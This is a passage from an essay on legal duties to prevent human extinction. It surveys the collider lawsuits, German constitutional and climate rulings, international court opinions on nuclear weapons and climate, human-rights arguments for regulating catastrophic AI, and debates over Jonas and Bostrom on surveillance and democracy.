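American judges also considered a challenge to the Large Hadron Collider, but they did not decide what the government owed anyone. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. They relied on a statute that requires an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process.

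Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, observed that the judge decided only whether a federal court had power under American law to hear these claims, which left open whether a state court could have heard them. The appeals court decided the appeal on standing, in a ruling reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). Wagner had to show a "credible threat of harm" to bring a claim, and the judges thought he had only a speculative fear. They added that an order against the US government would achieve nothing, because CERN controlled the collider and was not properly before the court.

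Wagner faced a similar problem to the woman in Zurich, since both courts required more than a fear. But the German judges had to describe the government's duty to explain why she had not shown a breach of it. The American statute concerns paperwork, so Wagner could have won at most a pause while officials wrote a report.

### Judging the scientists instead of the science

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson looked for a way for judges to decide such a claim on its merits. American courts rarely forbid an activity just because it is risky, but they can. In a 1946 case, a railway sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mine under a mountainside. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a train and refused. The appeal judges reversed the decision, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

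That principle is strict enough for the lawyer, but a judge must first know whether there is a gamble. Johnson argues that the usual tools for deciding this fail. American judges screen expert evidence partly by asking whether a theory is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. But the only direct test of the black-hole theory was to run the collider, and the scientists whose acceptance counted were the ones whose experiment was in question. Cost-benefit analysis was also unreliable. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses about the Brookhaven collider by less than half, which turned a loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion.

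Johnson's alternative is to examine how far anyone should trust the assurances of safety. A judge who can't follow the equations can still ask whether the underlying theory is new, how often such work contains mistakes, whether the scientists' working culture discourages doubt, and whether the authors stand to gain from the project. The collider did badly on several of these points:

- In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would not be powerful enough to make black holes for the foreseeable future. Two years later theorists showed that the new one might be. By 2003 the safety case relied on evaporation, which a respected theorist questioned in 2004, and in 2008 a new argument from white dwarfs took its place.
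- Four physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider calculated, on one set of assumptions, a risk of up to one in 5,000 that it would destroy the Earth, and described this as a comfortable margin of error. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning, they revised the figure to one in 50,000 and withdrew their view of what was acceptable.
- Every author of the two main papers on black holes at the Geneva collider had a connection with CERN.

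The possibility of a mistake also affects the numbers. Johnson takes from Ord and two colleagues the point that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a paper puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, a little above the retraction rate for life sciences papers. If it is flawed, assume the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the paper's own figure. Even a careful calculation can't be much more reliable than the people who made it. The weak part of this argument is the one in 1,000, for which nobody has evidence. The total risk can still be tiny if an independent reason makes disaster very unlikely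 even when the paper is wrong, as the cosmic rays did for the collider.

Johnson wanted a judge to hear witnesses and read internal documents before deciding whether to stop the collider. He thought a disaster was very unlikely and did not himself conclude that the collider should stop. But a court could use his questions to condemn almost any ambitious project, because frontier research is always new and complicated, and the people who understand it usually work in the field. The German judges feared this kind of veto. His questions work better as a check on whether the government has investigated properly. A court could accept that it should not judge the physics and still order the government to get a review from people with no stake in the collider, including a team assigned to argue that it is dangerous.

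### Duties to people not yet born

The woman in Zurich was defending her own life, but eleven years later the Constitutional Court considered what the state owes to people who don't exist yet. A German climate statute required the country to cut emissions by 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 and aimed for climate neutrality by 2050, but said too little about the years between. The *Order of the First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* (2021) allowed living complainants to challenge the statute although most of the harm lay in the future. The judges reasoned that a risk of future harm can already conflict with the constitution, especially when a course of events is irreversible once it has begun.

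The judges held that the state must protect the present population from climate change and must also protect future generations. The second duty is "objective", meaning that the state has it even though no particular person holds a matching right. This answers an old worry about duties to the unborn, who can't sue. But the duty leaves parliament wide discretion. A court will find a breach only if the state does nothing, or if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. The judges found no such breach in the climate statute.

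The complainants won on a different point. The constitution in effect limits how much more carbon dioxide Germany may emit, so every tonne parliament allows today leaves less for later. The complainants would have faced drastic restrictions after 2030, so parliament had to spread the burden more fairly over time. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) describes this as a right to a proportionate share of freedom over time. The right belonged to people already alive, who would live under those restrictions themselves.

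The same reasoning could apply to a limit on the total risk of extinction, with each licence using up part of that limit. But the law would first have to set the limit, as the constitution does for emissions.

### How close this comes to an existential duty

If German law governed the applicant's machine, its one in a thousand chance of causing extinction would be enough to rule it out. The applicant has conceded the danger, so objectors would not have to prove it, and a one in a thousand chance is too high to count as practically excluded. Better cures would not change this, because the judges did not say that a large enough benefit makes an apocalyptic risk acceptable. In this respect the test closely resembles a duty not to endanger that includes a threshold.

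Benefits still influence where the threshold lies. The judges tolerate residual risk because people could hardly run a modern society or do basic research without it. But they weigh those benefits only once, when they decide what "practically excluded" means, so an applicant can't loosen the threshold by promising more benefits. The standard also doesn't solve the problem of many small risks, since a hundred projects might each meet it even if their combined risk does not.

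The order contains something like both existential duties. A state must not take part in a dangerous project, which is a duty not to endanger. A state that merely learns of the danger must take suitable precautions, which resembles a duty to preserve but demands much less. The chamber didn't have to consider a project that creates one risk of extinction and removes a larger one. Read literally, the order would forbid the state to build the machine that lowers the century's total risk from 2 percent to 1.5, because the machine's own 0.5 percent chance of destroying humanity is not practically excluded. A defender of the machine could answer that it is itself a precaution against the other dangers. The order doesn't settle which argument should win.

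The German test also rests on different foundations from Jonas's. It protects people's lives, so a technology that killed all but a few people would fail it too. For the same reason, it doesn't obviously apply if everyone freely decides to have no more children. The 2021 order doesn't change this. The constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind, and the judges applied that duty to the world those generations will inherit, without holding that there must be such generations.

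### When the experts disagree

The collider was an easy case because the physicists on one side had detailed evidence, while those on the other had little more than a possibility that no one had refuted. Johnson lists genetic engineering and artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might raise a harder case. One example would be if half the specialists in a field thought that a new machine could kill everyone, and could explain how, while the other half thought they were wrong.

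An objector would get past the first step, because these warnings are not isolated and scientists are discussing them in a form that others can examine. The government would then have to weigh the two sides, and it might sincerely find the optimists more convincing. Under the collider order, a court could not overrule it on the science. But the order also requires the government to rule out the catastrophe the other side fears, and finding the optimists more convincing does not do that. A court could accept the government's view that the machine is probably safe and still hold that probable safety is not enough when the possible harm is the end of the world.

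The government may rely on knowledge that has stood up to testing. For the collider, it had established physics and a natural experiment that had been running in the atmosphere since long before humans existed. For a machine whose behaviour no established theory predicts, it has much less to rely on. The demand for technical rigour would then apply to optimists as well as objectors, because neither would have a tested theory to support their claims.

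The state's duty would depend on its own part in the project. It would have to withdraw from a laboratory that it ran or paid for. If a private company ran the project, the state could choose among precautions, from compulsory testing to a ban, and the judges would intervene only if its choice was plainly inadequate. The chamber did not say whether granting a licence counts as taking part. If it does, the regulator would have to refuse the licence. If it does not, a private company could be allowed to build a machine that the state could not, although the two machines would be equally deadly.

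German courts have even less power over a builder outside Germany. The woman in Zurich asked only that Germany use its influence in an organisation it belonged to, and the chamber did not decide whether the duty to protect applies to such an organisation. If the laboratory belongs to another country, German judges can order their own government to object, but they can't order anyone to switch off the machine.

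## Whether international law already contains a duty to preserve humanity

A rule that could stop a laboratory in any country would have to bind states. No world parliament exists to pass such a rule, so it would have to come from treaties states have signed, from customary law (what states do out of a sense of legal duty), or from peremptory norms (prohibitions that states accept none of them may ever violate).

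### How a rule comes to bind states

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its members to possess or use such weapons. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined this one.

Customary international law binds even states that have signed no treaty. It forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. On the usual view, a state can escape a new customary rule only by objecting persistently while the rule is forming.

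A peremptory norm binds every state, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that helps to codify international law, set out a test for such norms. The norm must already belong to general international law, which usually means custom, and the international community of states as a whole must accept it as a rule that permits no departure. This requires a very large and representative majority of states, but not unanimity. The Commission's list of examples, which it describes as incomplete, includes the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression but does not mention human extinction or the environment.

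Who may complain about a breach is a separate question. If one country breaks a trade agreement with another, usually only the injured country can object. But states owe some obligations *erga omnes*, to the international community as a whole, and any state may object to a breach of those. In 2019, on a similar principle, The Gambia took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. The victims weren't Gambian, but the court let the case go ahead because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others obey it. Every peremptory norm creates obligations *erga omnes*, but rules that aren't peremptory can create them too.

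A duty not to endanger humanity would therefore bind most firmly as a peremptory norm. It would outrank other rules, states couldn't waive it by treaty, and any of them could complain of a breach. Even then, it would depend on states accepting it, and they could replace it with a later peremptory norm. The Commission's test can't establish the duty Jonas wanted, which would hold whether or not anyone agreed to it.

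### One state's survival against everyone's

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Fourteen judges answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). They said these weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, and that using them would seriously endanger future generations. They then looked for a rule that forbids using them.

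In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. It rejected three possible grounds for one. Treaties ban poisoned weapons, but states have taken this to mean weapons whose main effect is to poison. States did not give up their right of self-defence when they signed environmental treaties. The ban on genocide applies only to someone who intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. This requirement also limits the ban's use against other catastrophic technologies, because a company that risks everyone's life doesn't intend to destroy anyone.

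The laws of war came closest. They forbid weapons that can't be used in a way that distinguishes civilians from soldiers, and the judges thought nuclear weapons could hardly meet this requirement, so using them would "generally" be unlawful. But the judges recognised every state's right to survive, and noted that many states had relied for years on nuclear deterrence. They could not say whether a state may use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the answer, and the casting vote of the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it.

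Suppose a country of 10 million people faces annihilation and can save itself only with a nuclear strike. If the strike has more than a one-in-800 chance of escalating into a war that kills all eight billion people, the expected deaths exceed the lives it would save. Expected welfare and a duty to preserve humanity would then both forbid the strike, though the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion leaves its legality open. Bedjaoui wrote in a separate declaration that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival ahead of mankind's without hesitation.

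The judges declined to estimate the risk of escalation. Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships at sea might kill few civilians. The judges replied that no state defending such limited strikes had said exactly when they would be justified or whether they would tend to escalate, so they neither accepted nor rejected the argument.

### Whether law can permit the end of those it serves

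Two of the judges who voted against the compromise wanted the court to declare every use of nuclear weapons unlawful. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, Shahabuddeen (1996) asked which should give way if a state's need to defend itself conflicts with the need to keep the human species alive. He thought the UN Charter answers this indirectly. Because there can be no states without people, the Charter assumes that mankind will continue, though it doesn't stipulate this.

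Shahabuddeen also objected to starting from the principle that states may do whatever no rule forbids, which is the traditional reading of the *Lotus* case, decided by an earlier world court in 1927. He thought that an act with such global consequences needs positive authorisation, and that nuclear weapons have none. Like the stricter of the two rules attributed to Compton, this puts the burden on whoever wants to take the risk.

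Weeramantry (1996) argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* that a country under attack may defend itself only with lawful weapons, and that nobody claims it may answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons. He quoted Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, who expected leaders on both sides of a nuclear exchange to respond to each strike with a larger one. Self-defence would then probably end in all-out war. Weeramantry wrote that no nation is "entitled to risk the destruction of civilization for its own national benefit".

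That sentence is close to what the lawyer wants to tell the applicant. Weeramantry supported it by citing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had observed that people who discuss how to live together are planning for survival, not for "a suicide club". Weeramantry concluded that a legal system can't contain a rule that lets one member destroy the whole community, because the system would perish with the community. He also applied a test of fairness from John Rawls, arguing that a country that didn't know whether it would have nuclear weapons would never agree to rules that let others annihilate it, especially in a quarrel it had no part in.

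Weeramantry's argument about survival does not establish a duty to preserve humanity, if he meant it to. Like Tiarsmith's argument from morality, it shows that law needs people, but not that anyone must make sure there are always people.

The argument works better against a legal permission for any state to destroy all the others, since states would have had very little reason to join a legal system that allowed this. Rawls's test supports the same conclusion, and both apply to a machine as easily as to a bomb. But a country that didn't know whether it would own the machine might accept some risk in return for a share of the cures, whereas a nuclear war offers most countries nothing. So the test counts strongly against a builder who keeps the benefits, but less so if the builder would have to share them.

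Weeramantry also considered the case of a tyrant who threatens everyone's freedom. He quoted Nagendra Singh, a former president of the court, who thought it arrogant for a single nation to decide that humanity must be destroyed to save it from bondage. Part of Singh's reason was that nuclear war would certainly cripple humanity, while the loss of dignity the war was supposed to prevent might never happen.

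### A peremptory ban on ruining the ecosystem

Nearly thirty years later, another court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, found a peremptory norm that protects the conditions of life. The court interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, and Chile and Colombia had asked it what states must do about climate change. Its answer, Advisory Opinion 32/25, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), called the climate emergency an existential threat to humankind's future, according to an article on Verfassungsblog (2025).

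The peremptory norm appears in paragraphs 287 to 294. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* summarises it as an absolute ban on human conduct that causes massive and irreversible harm to the vital balance of the ecosystem. According to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), no international court had explicitly recognised such a norm before. The wording Columbia quotes covers conduct that "may irreversibly affect" the ecosystem, so a state could break the rule by creating a risk, even if no harm followed.

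The majority relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which judges interpret legal protections so that they work in practice. People can't enjoy a right to life, or any other right, on a planet that no longer supports them. If states may never abandon the most basic of these rights, they also may not destroy the conditions that all of them depend on.

The argument from effectiveness depends on what the existing rules need in order to work, whereas the Commission's test depends on what states accept. Three of the seven judges voted against the finding. The majority's approach is attractive because states that profit from a danger are unlikely to accept a rule against it. But a court that can announce a peremptory norm without their acceptance makes law for countries that never agreed to let it do so, which gives them an easy excuse to ignore the result.

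The argument may also prove too much. Rights depend on harvests and working courts as well as on a stable climate, yet few lawyers would say that a government breaks a peremptory norm when it underfunds its judges. The best reply is that a ruined ecosystem, unlike a court system, can't be restored. That reply is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to extinction. If irreversible damage to the conditions for rights is enough to break a peremptory norm, the loss of everyone who could have rights must be enough too.

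However, the judges' norm protects only the common ecosystem that makes life possible. An engineered plague that killed every human and spared other species would leave forests and oceans in better condition. To apply the norm to such a plague, or to an AI that attacked only people, a later court would have to repeat the argument from effectiveness and draw a new conclusion from it.

According to Euronews (2025), Nancy Hernández López, the court's president, told reporters that irreversible environmental harm has "consequences of existential proportions" and that states must protect and restore ecosystems as well as refrain from damaging them. The opinion therefore contains a counterpart to each existential duty, though both counterparts concern the environment. The court also recognised a right to a healthy climate, which ASIL Insights (2025) describes as protecting present and future generations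 together.

Lawyers and campaigners have reacted differently to the opinion. A June 2026 Verfassungsblog article calls the peremptory norm the opinion's "most legally audacious" step, judged by how international law is normally made. *Opinión Consultiva 32*, by the environmental law group AIDA, welcomes the opinion as a vital tool for judges and says it carries legal weight for every member of the Organization of American States. That weight is only persuasive, because an advisory opinion doesn't order anyone to do anything. The United States is a member but has never ratified the American Convention.

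### The climate opinion from The Hague

On 23 July 2025, less than three weeks after the Inter-American Court released its opinion, the International Court of Justice gave its own advisory opinion on climate change. It too described climate change as an existential problem of planetary proportions, but it found no peremptory norm. It held unanimously that customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and to cooperate in doing so. States owe these duties *erga omnes*, that is, to the international community as a whole.

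Iglesias, in *Indigenous Peoples and Climate Justice*, finds a similar contrast in how the two opinions treat indigenous peoples. Both courts recognise climate change as an existential threat, but the Inter-American Court draws more legal consequences from it for these peoples than the International Court of Justice does. Calling a threat existential evidently doesn't settle what the law requires, since the Inter-American Court derived a rule without exceptions and the International Court of Justice derived a duty to take proper care.

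The more modest opinion is probably more useful to the regulator, because it rests on a rule that states already accept. The duty to prevent serious harm across borders is older than climate law. In 2001 the International Law Commission set out how it applies to hazardous activities, including those with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, as long as the harm is caused physically. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth seems to fit that description. The state where the builder works would have to assess the risk, require a licence, and warn and consult the countries in danger.

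The builder's state would not have to refuse the licence. Under the Commission's articles, the countries concerned should seek a fair balance of interests, partly by weighing the activity's social, economic and technical advantages against its potential harm. If they can't agree, the builder's state may go ahead as long as it takes the others' interests into account. This method resembles the economist's, and an applicant whose project offered larger benefits could use it to reopen the question.

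Enforcing a duty owed to everyone also requires a court with jurisdiction over the state that breaks it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to do this. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so only the cases against them went ahead. In 2016 the court dismissed those three as well, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

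### Precaution and the right to life

Another route is through human-rights bodies, which already hear complaints against governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the Hong Kong law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues that states have a duty to regulate AI because the precautionary principle requires them to act before scientists agree about the danger, and the right to life gives that principle a basis in binding treaties.

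The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and refers to "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out that states have since extended precaution to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They conclude that the principle has become a general principle of international law and also covers AI.

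That conclusion goes beyond what most courts have said. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 it said that states must apply precaution to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Both statements concerned the environment, and some scholars still confine the principle to environmental matters. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports these doubts but argues that the principle was always meant to protect human life, because the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. That argument gives states a good reason to extend the principle beyond the environment, but it is weaker evidence that they have already done so.

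It is also unclear what precaution demands. The weakest version only permits a government to act. WTO judges have held that a country may base its health rules on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A stronger version requires governments to act, and the strongest requires the builder to prove that the product is safe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden favour the strongest version for AI, because developers know most about what they are building. They admit that it lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

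The difference between permission and obligation matters a great deal to the regulator. If it refuses the licence and a trading partner complains, it has a good legal defence even if most experts think the machine is safe. A worried neighbour would find it much harder to challenge a decision to grant the licence.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the words "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration do not call for cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and someone still has to choose that level. This is correct, but the Declaration doesn't set the level either.

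### What the right to life requires

The right to life offers more support for a duty to preserve humanity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect it by law. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. It added that states can violate the right even if nobody dies. This is especially useful for extinction because it allows people to complain beforehand, when nobody could complain afterwards.

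The comment also describes environmental damage as a threat to the ability of present and future generations to enjoy the right to life, and endorses precaution against it. It goes further on nuclear weapons than the judges did in 1996. It says that the threat or use of weapons that destroy life on a catastrophic scale is incompatible with the right, and makes no exception for a state whose survival is at stake. A general comment is an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it doesn't bind states as the treaty does.

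Druzin, Boute and Ramsden find further support in rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which has required governments to protect people from mudslides and from a dangerous rubbish tip, and to regulate hospitals for patients' safety. The court has also said that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, a duty that seems easy to extend to AI.

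But nobody doubted that mud can bury a town or that a rubbish tip can explode. People disagree about whether the danger from AI exists, as they did about the collider. Complainants have done worse when the danger was uncertain. In 1997 the European court rejected a complaint by Swiss villagers about a nuclear power station's new licence, because they hadn't shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

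In 2022 the Human Rights Committee decided a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders that Australia had done too little to protect their low-lying homes from rising seas. The Committee was willing to consider threats to life ten to fifteen years ahead, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* takes as a sign that danger need not be imminent. But it did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to build defences or move people. It found violations of the islanders' rights to home life and culture instead. The Committee's reasoning on the right to life might help someone who complains about extinction, since nobody can relocate humanity, but a government could equally answer that it still had time to make the technology safe.

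Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also argue that extinction could never be proportionate to a legitimate aim such as medical research or national defence. Supporters of the expected-welfare approach will agree. The dispute is over whether a small *chance* of extinction can be proportionate to a large benefit, and a judgement about the outcome alone doesn't settle that. If it did, driving on an errand would never be permissible, because every drive carries a small chance of killing a child and no errand is worth a child's death.

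The cases support a duty to investigate and regulate, and a government that ignored credible warnings about AI would probably violate it. They don't show that a government must refuse a machine if a proper assessment finds a one-in-a-thousand risk. Due diligence concerns how carefully a state behaves, and courts leave governments considerable freedom to choose their measures. The German test of practical exclusion is stricter because it concerns the risk that remains after those measures.

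Another obstacle is that a state's duties may not extend to people abroad. The Inter-American Court said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious harm to people in other countries if it controls the cause. The European court took a narrower view in 2024, when it held that six young Portuguese people who complained about the emissions of many other European countries were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The machine would endanger everyone on Earth, but under the European approach, most people could complain only about their own governments. Complaints against the countries with the leading AI companies are even harder to bring. The United States has ratified the Covenant but doesn't let individuals complain to the Committee, and China has never ratified it.

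The German international lawyer Silja Voeneky also starts from human rights, in a 2018 chapter on how to govern existential risks legitimately. She focuses less on whether an obligation already exists than on what would make rules on such risks acceptable to the people they govern. In her view, any such rule must at least respect human rights, but can weigh risks and benefits within that limit. This suits the regulator's problem well, because rights can count both for and against restricting a technology. Those against include researchers' right to scientific freedom and patients' claim to treatment. Her approach resembles the duty not to endanger with a threshold, and it has the same gap, since no human-rights treaty states how small a risk of everyone's death must be to be acceptable.

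### The living and humankind

All these human-rights arguments are about protecting individual people's lives. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on present generations' responsibilities towards future ones that also addresses the survival of humanity as a whole. Article 3 says that present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with respect for human dignity. Article 6 says that scientific and technological progress should not impair the preservation of the human species.

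This is the nearest thing in international documents to Jonas's imperative. Like that imperative, the declaration protects humanity's character as well as its existence, since it says that nothing may undermine the nature and form of human life. That phrase is as open to abuse as Jonas's word "genuine", and "should strive" does not specify how much a generation must give up. More importantly, states can adopt a declaration without binding themselves.

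| Source | What it protects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 nuclear weapons opinion | People in war and neutral states, with a possible exception when a state's survival is at stake | Advisory, interpreting binding law |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | The ecosystem that makes life possible | Advisory; three judges dissented on the norm |
| 2025 climate opinion from The Hague | The climate system and those who depend on it | Advisory, interpreting binding law |
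| General Comment 36 | Each person's life | Authoritative reading of a binding treaty |
| UNESCO declaration | Humankind's continued existence | Not binding |

Of these sources, only the UNESCO declaration would give anyone a reason to object if everyone freely chose to have no more children. Weeramantry's argument doesn't cover that case either, because no member of the community would be destroying the others.

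This gap matters little for most decisions about technology, because a machine that ended humanity would also kill the people alive at the time. It matters more if everyone knowingly accepts a risk in return for the benefits, because the right to life is then a weaker reason to refuse the risk than a duty to humankind would be.

### What states would have to accept

A ban on deliberately ending humanity might pass the Commission's test without any argument from effectiveness. No state claims a right to exterminate the human race, and doing so would destroy every national and ethnic group that the peremptory ban on genocide protects. Governments would be very unlikely to argue for an exception.

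The regulator needs a ban on *risking* humanity's end, and the evidence that such a ban exists is much weaker. Nuclear deterrence works only if a state is credibly prepared to use its weapons, and the judges in 1996 treated the policy of deterrence as evidence against a complete prohibition on their use. States that rely on deterrence accept some danger of a war that could escape their control. As long as they defend this policy as lawful, they can hardly also accept that no state may ever endanger humanity to protect itself.

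States could begin with a narrower rule that nobody may endanger humanity for commercial gain or scientific curiosity, and leave self-defence for later. This would cover a company that wanted to sell cures, but a government could escape the rule by calling the same machine a weapon.

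## Whether a democracy can accept a duty that majorities may not waive

A country that accepted such a rule would have to hold its own voters to it. Suppose the regulator refuses the licence and an opposition party promises to grant it. The voters know about the one-in-a-thousand risk, want the cures anyway, and give the party 60 percent of the vote. If the duty not to endanger humanity is binding, the new government must refuse the licence too. Its voters then go without the cures, partly to protect people not yet born.

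Democracies already stop majorities from doing some things, such as closing down a newspaper they hate. A lawyer arguing for a duty to preserve humanity has to show that majorities should also be stopped from risking human extinction. Jonas, who took the duty very seriously, doubted that voters would accept it.

### Jonas on tyranny

In the political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas assumes that humanity is heading for an ecological catastrophe and that people in rich countries will have to consume much less. Elected politicians need those people's consent to cuts that an autocrat could simply order. In a passage that Dinneen quotes, Jonas considers whether a crisis might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny." He thought a communist government might suit the task better than a capitalist one, because people under communism had learned frugality. He even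 considered what Plato called a noble lie, in which leaders would win support for austerity by promising a utopia they didn't believe in. But he also hoped that the grim truth might inspire people without any lie.

The political theorist Kerry Whiteside thinks Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarianism, because if ordinary people can't follow the science and won't restrain themselves, somebody has to overrule them. Whiteside also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an ideal communism, though Dinneen replies that Jonas does discuss the failings of actual communist states. Chernilo thinks Jonas wanted a benevolent technocracy rather than an open dictatorship, but was too impressed by central planning. Soviet history supports that criticism. A government that can impose sacrifices without public consent can also impose risks in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its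 biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as part of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into restraint while they can still choose it. That fits Jonas's remark that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* can serve a similar purpose. But it doesn't fully clear him, since Dinneen accepts that compulsion would become necessary if people waited too long. Hein Berdinesen, in a sympathetic essay, reports that Jonas would have accepted a temporary green dictatorship if the situation required one. It is hard to see who would make the dictator leave. Berdinesen asks who would want to carry out such a revolution, and concludes that only reform is left.

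Jonas's own theory counts against the noble lie. He wanted humanity to survive because people can take responsibility, and a government that deceives its citizens for their own good treats them as if they couldn't.

*La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023) describes an "eco-authoritarian dilemma", in which voters won't tolerate the measures that nature requires. It suggests that a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe could resolve the dilemma, because people who accept the picture will see the restrictions as the lesser evil. This is a more attractive use of fear, since it persuades voters instead of taking the decision away from them. It works best when scientists agree, as they broadly do about climate change. If half the experts think a machine is safe, voters may dismiss the picture as a scare story.

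Jonas's worry also applies less to refusing licences than to limiting consumption. He wanted almost everyone in rich countries to give up things they already had. Refusing a licence stops one builder, and everyone else loses a benefit they had hoped for but never had. That loss can be terrible for someone who is ill, but a government doesn't need to police the whole population to enforce the refusal.

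### When anyone could build the weapon

A democracy might need to accept such a duty if the dangerous technology were cheap and simple. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one example, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have built a nuclear bomb at home. Physicists were lucky that the bomb needs materials that are hard to make.

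If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is 8,000 people worldwide. Even if the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still succeed, and each could destroy a city. Ordinary policing falls far short of that rate. Bostrom therefore argues that a world with such a technology would need preventive policing that almost nobody could escape, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part.

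Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would watch for suspicious behaviour, and officials could send drones or police to intervene. He does not recommend this all things considered. He says the possibility of a black ball gives us some reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but other reasons may outweigh it. His definition of devastation is also much broader than extinction, and includes the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade.

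Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that powers like these are themselves a catastrophic danger. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency, and the threat of extinction could justify almost any power. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to order a nuclear strike, and to build a large system of official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this made the country safer. They also cite a study that found natural disasters killed more people where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and badly run governments may use such powers more often.

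A more basic problem is that the states, armed forces and large technology companies that build the most dangerous technologies would also control the surveillance. Someone who captured a world surveillance state would have no foreign rivals, and dissidents would have nowhere to flee. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years. A world government that killed the same share of the world's population would exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is 15 percent.

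Cremer and Kemp think people can often stop developing a dangerous technology. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of weather modification, and research seems to have declined. But changing the weather takes aircraft and a government budget, so the example is weak evidence about a bomb that anyone could make in a garage. If such a bomb existed, a ban without close surveillance would fail. People might still find other protection, as vaccines could protect them from a home-made virus. If they can't, the best time to defend liberty is before the technology becomes easy to make, when a regulator can still stop it by refusing a few licences.

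Suppose universal surveillance would lower this century's risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent but create a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny. If a duty to preserve humanity's existence had lexical priority, it would require the surveillance. A duty not to endanger humanity would not, because the risk of extinction would come from other people. Anyone who values both survival and freedom therefore has a strong reason to prefer the second duty, at least as the one that outranks everything else.

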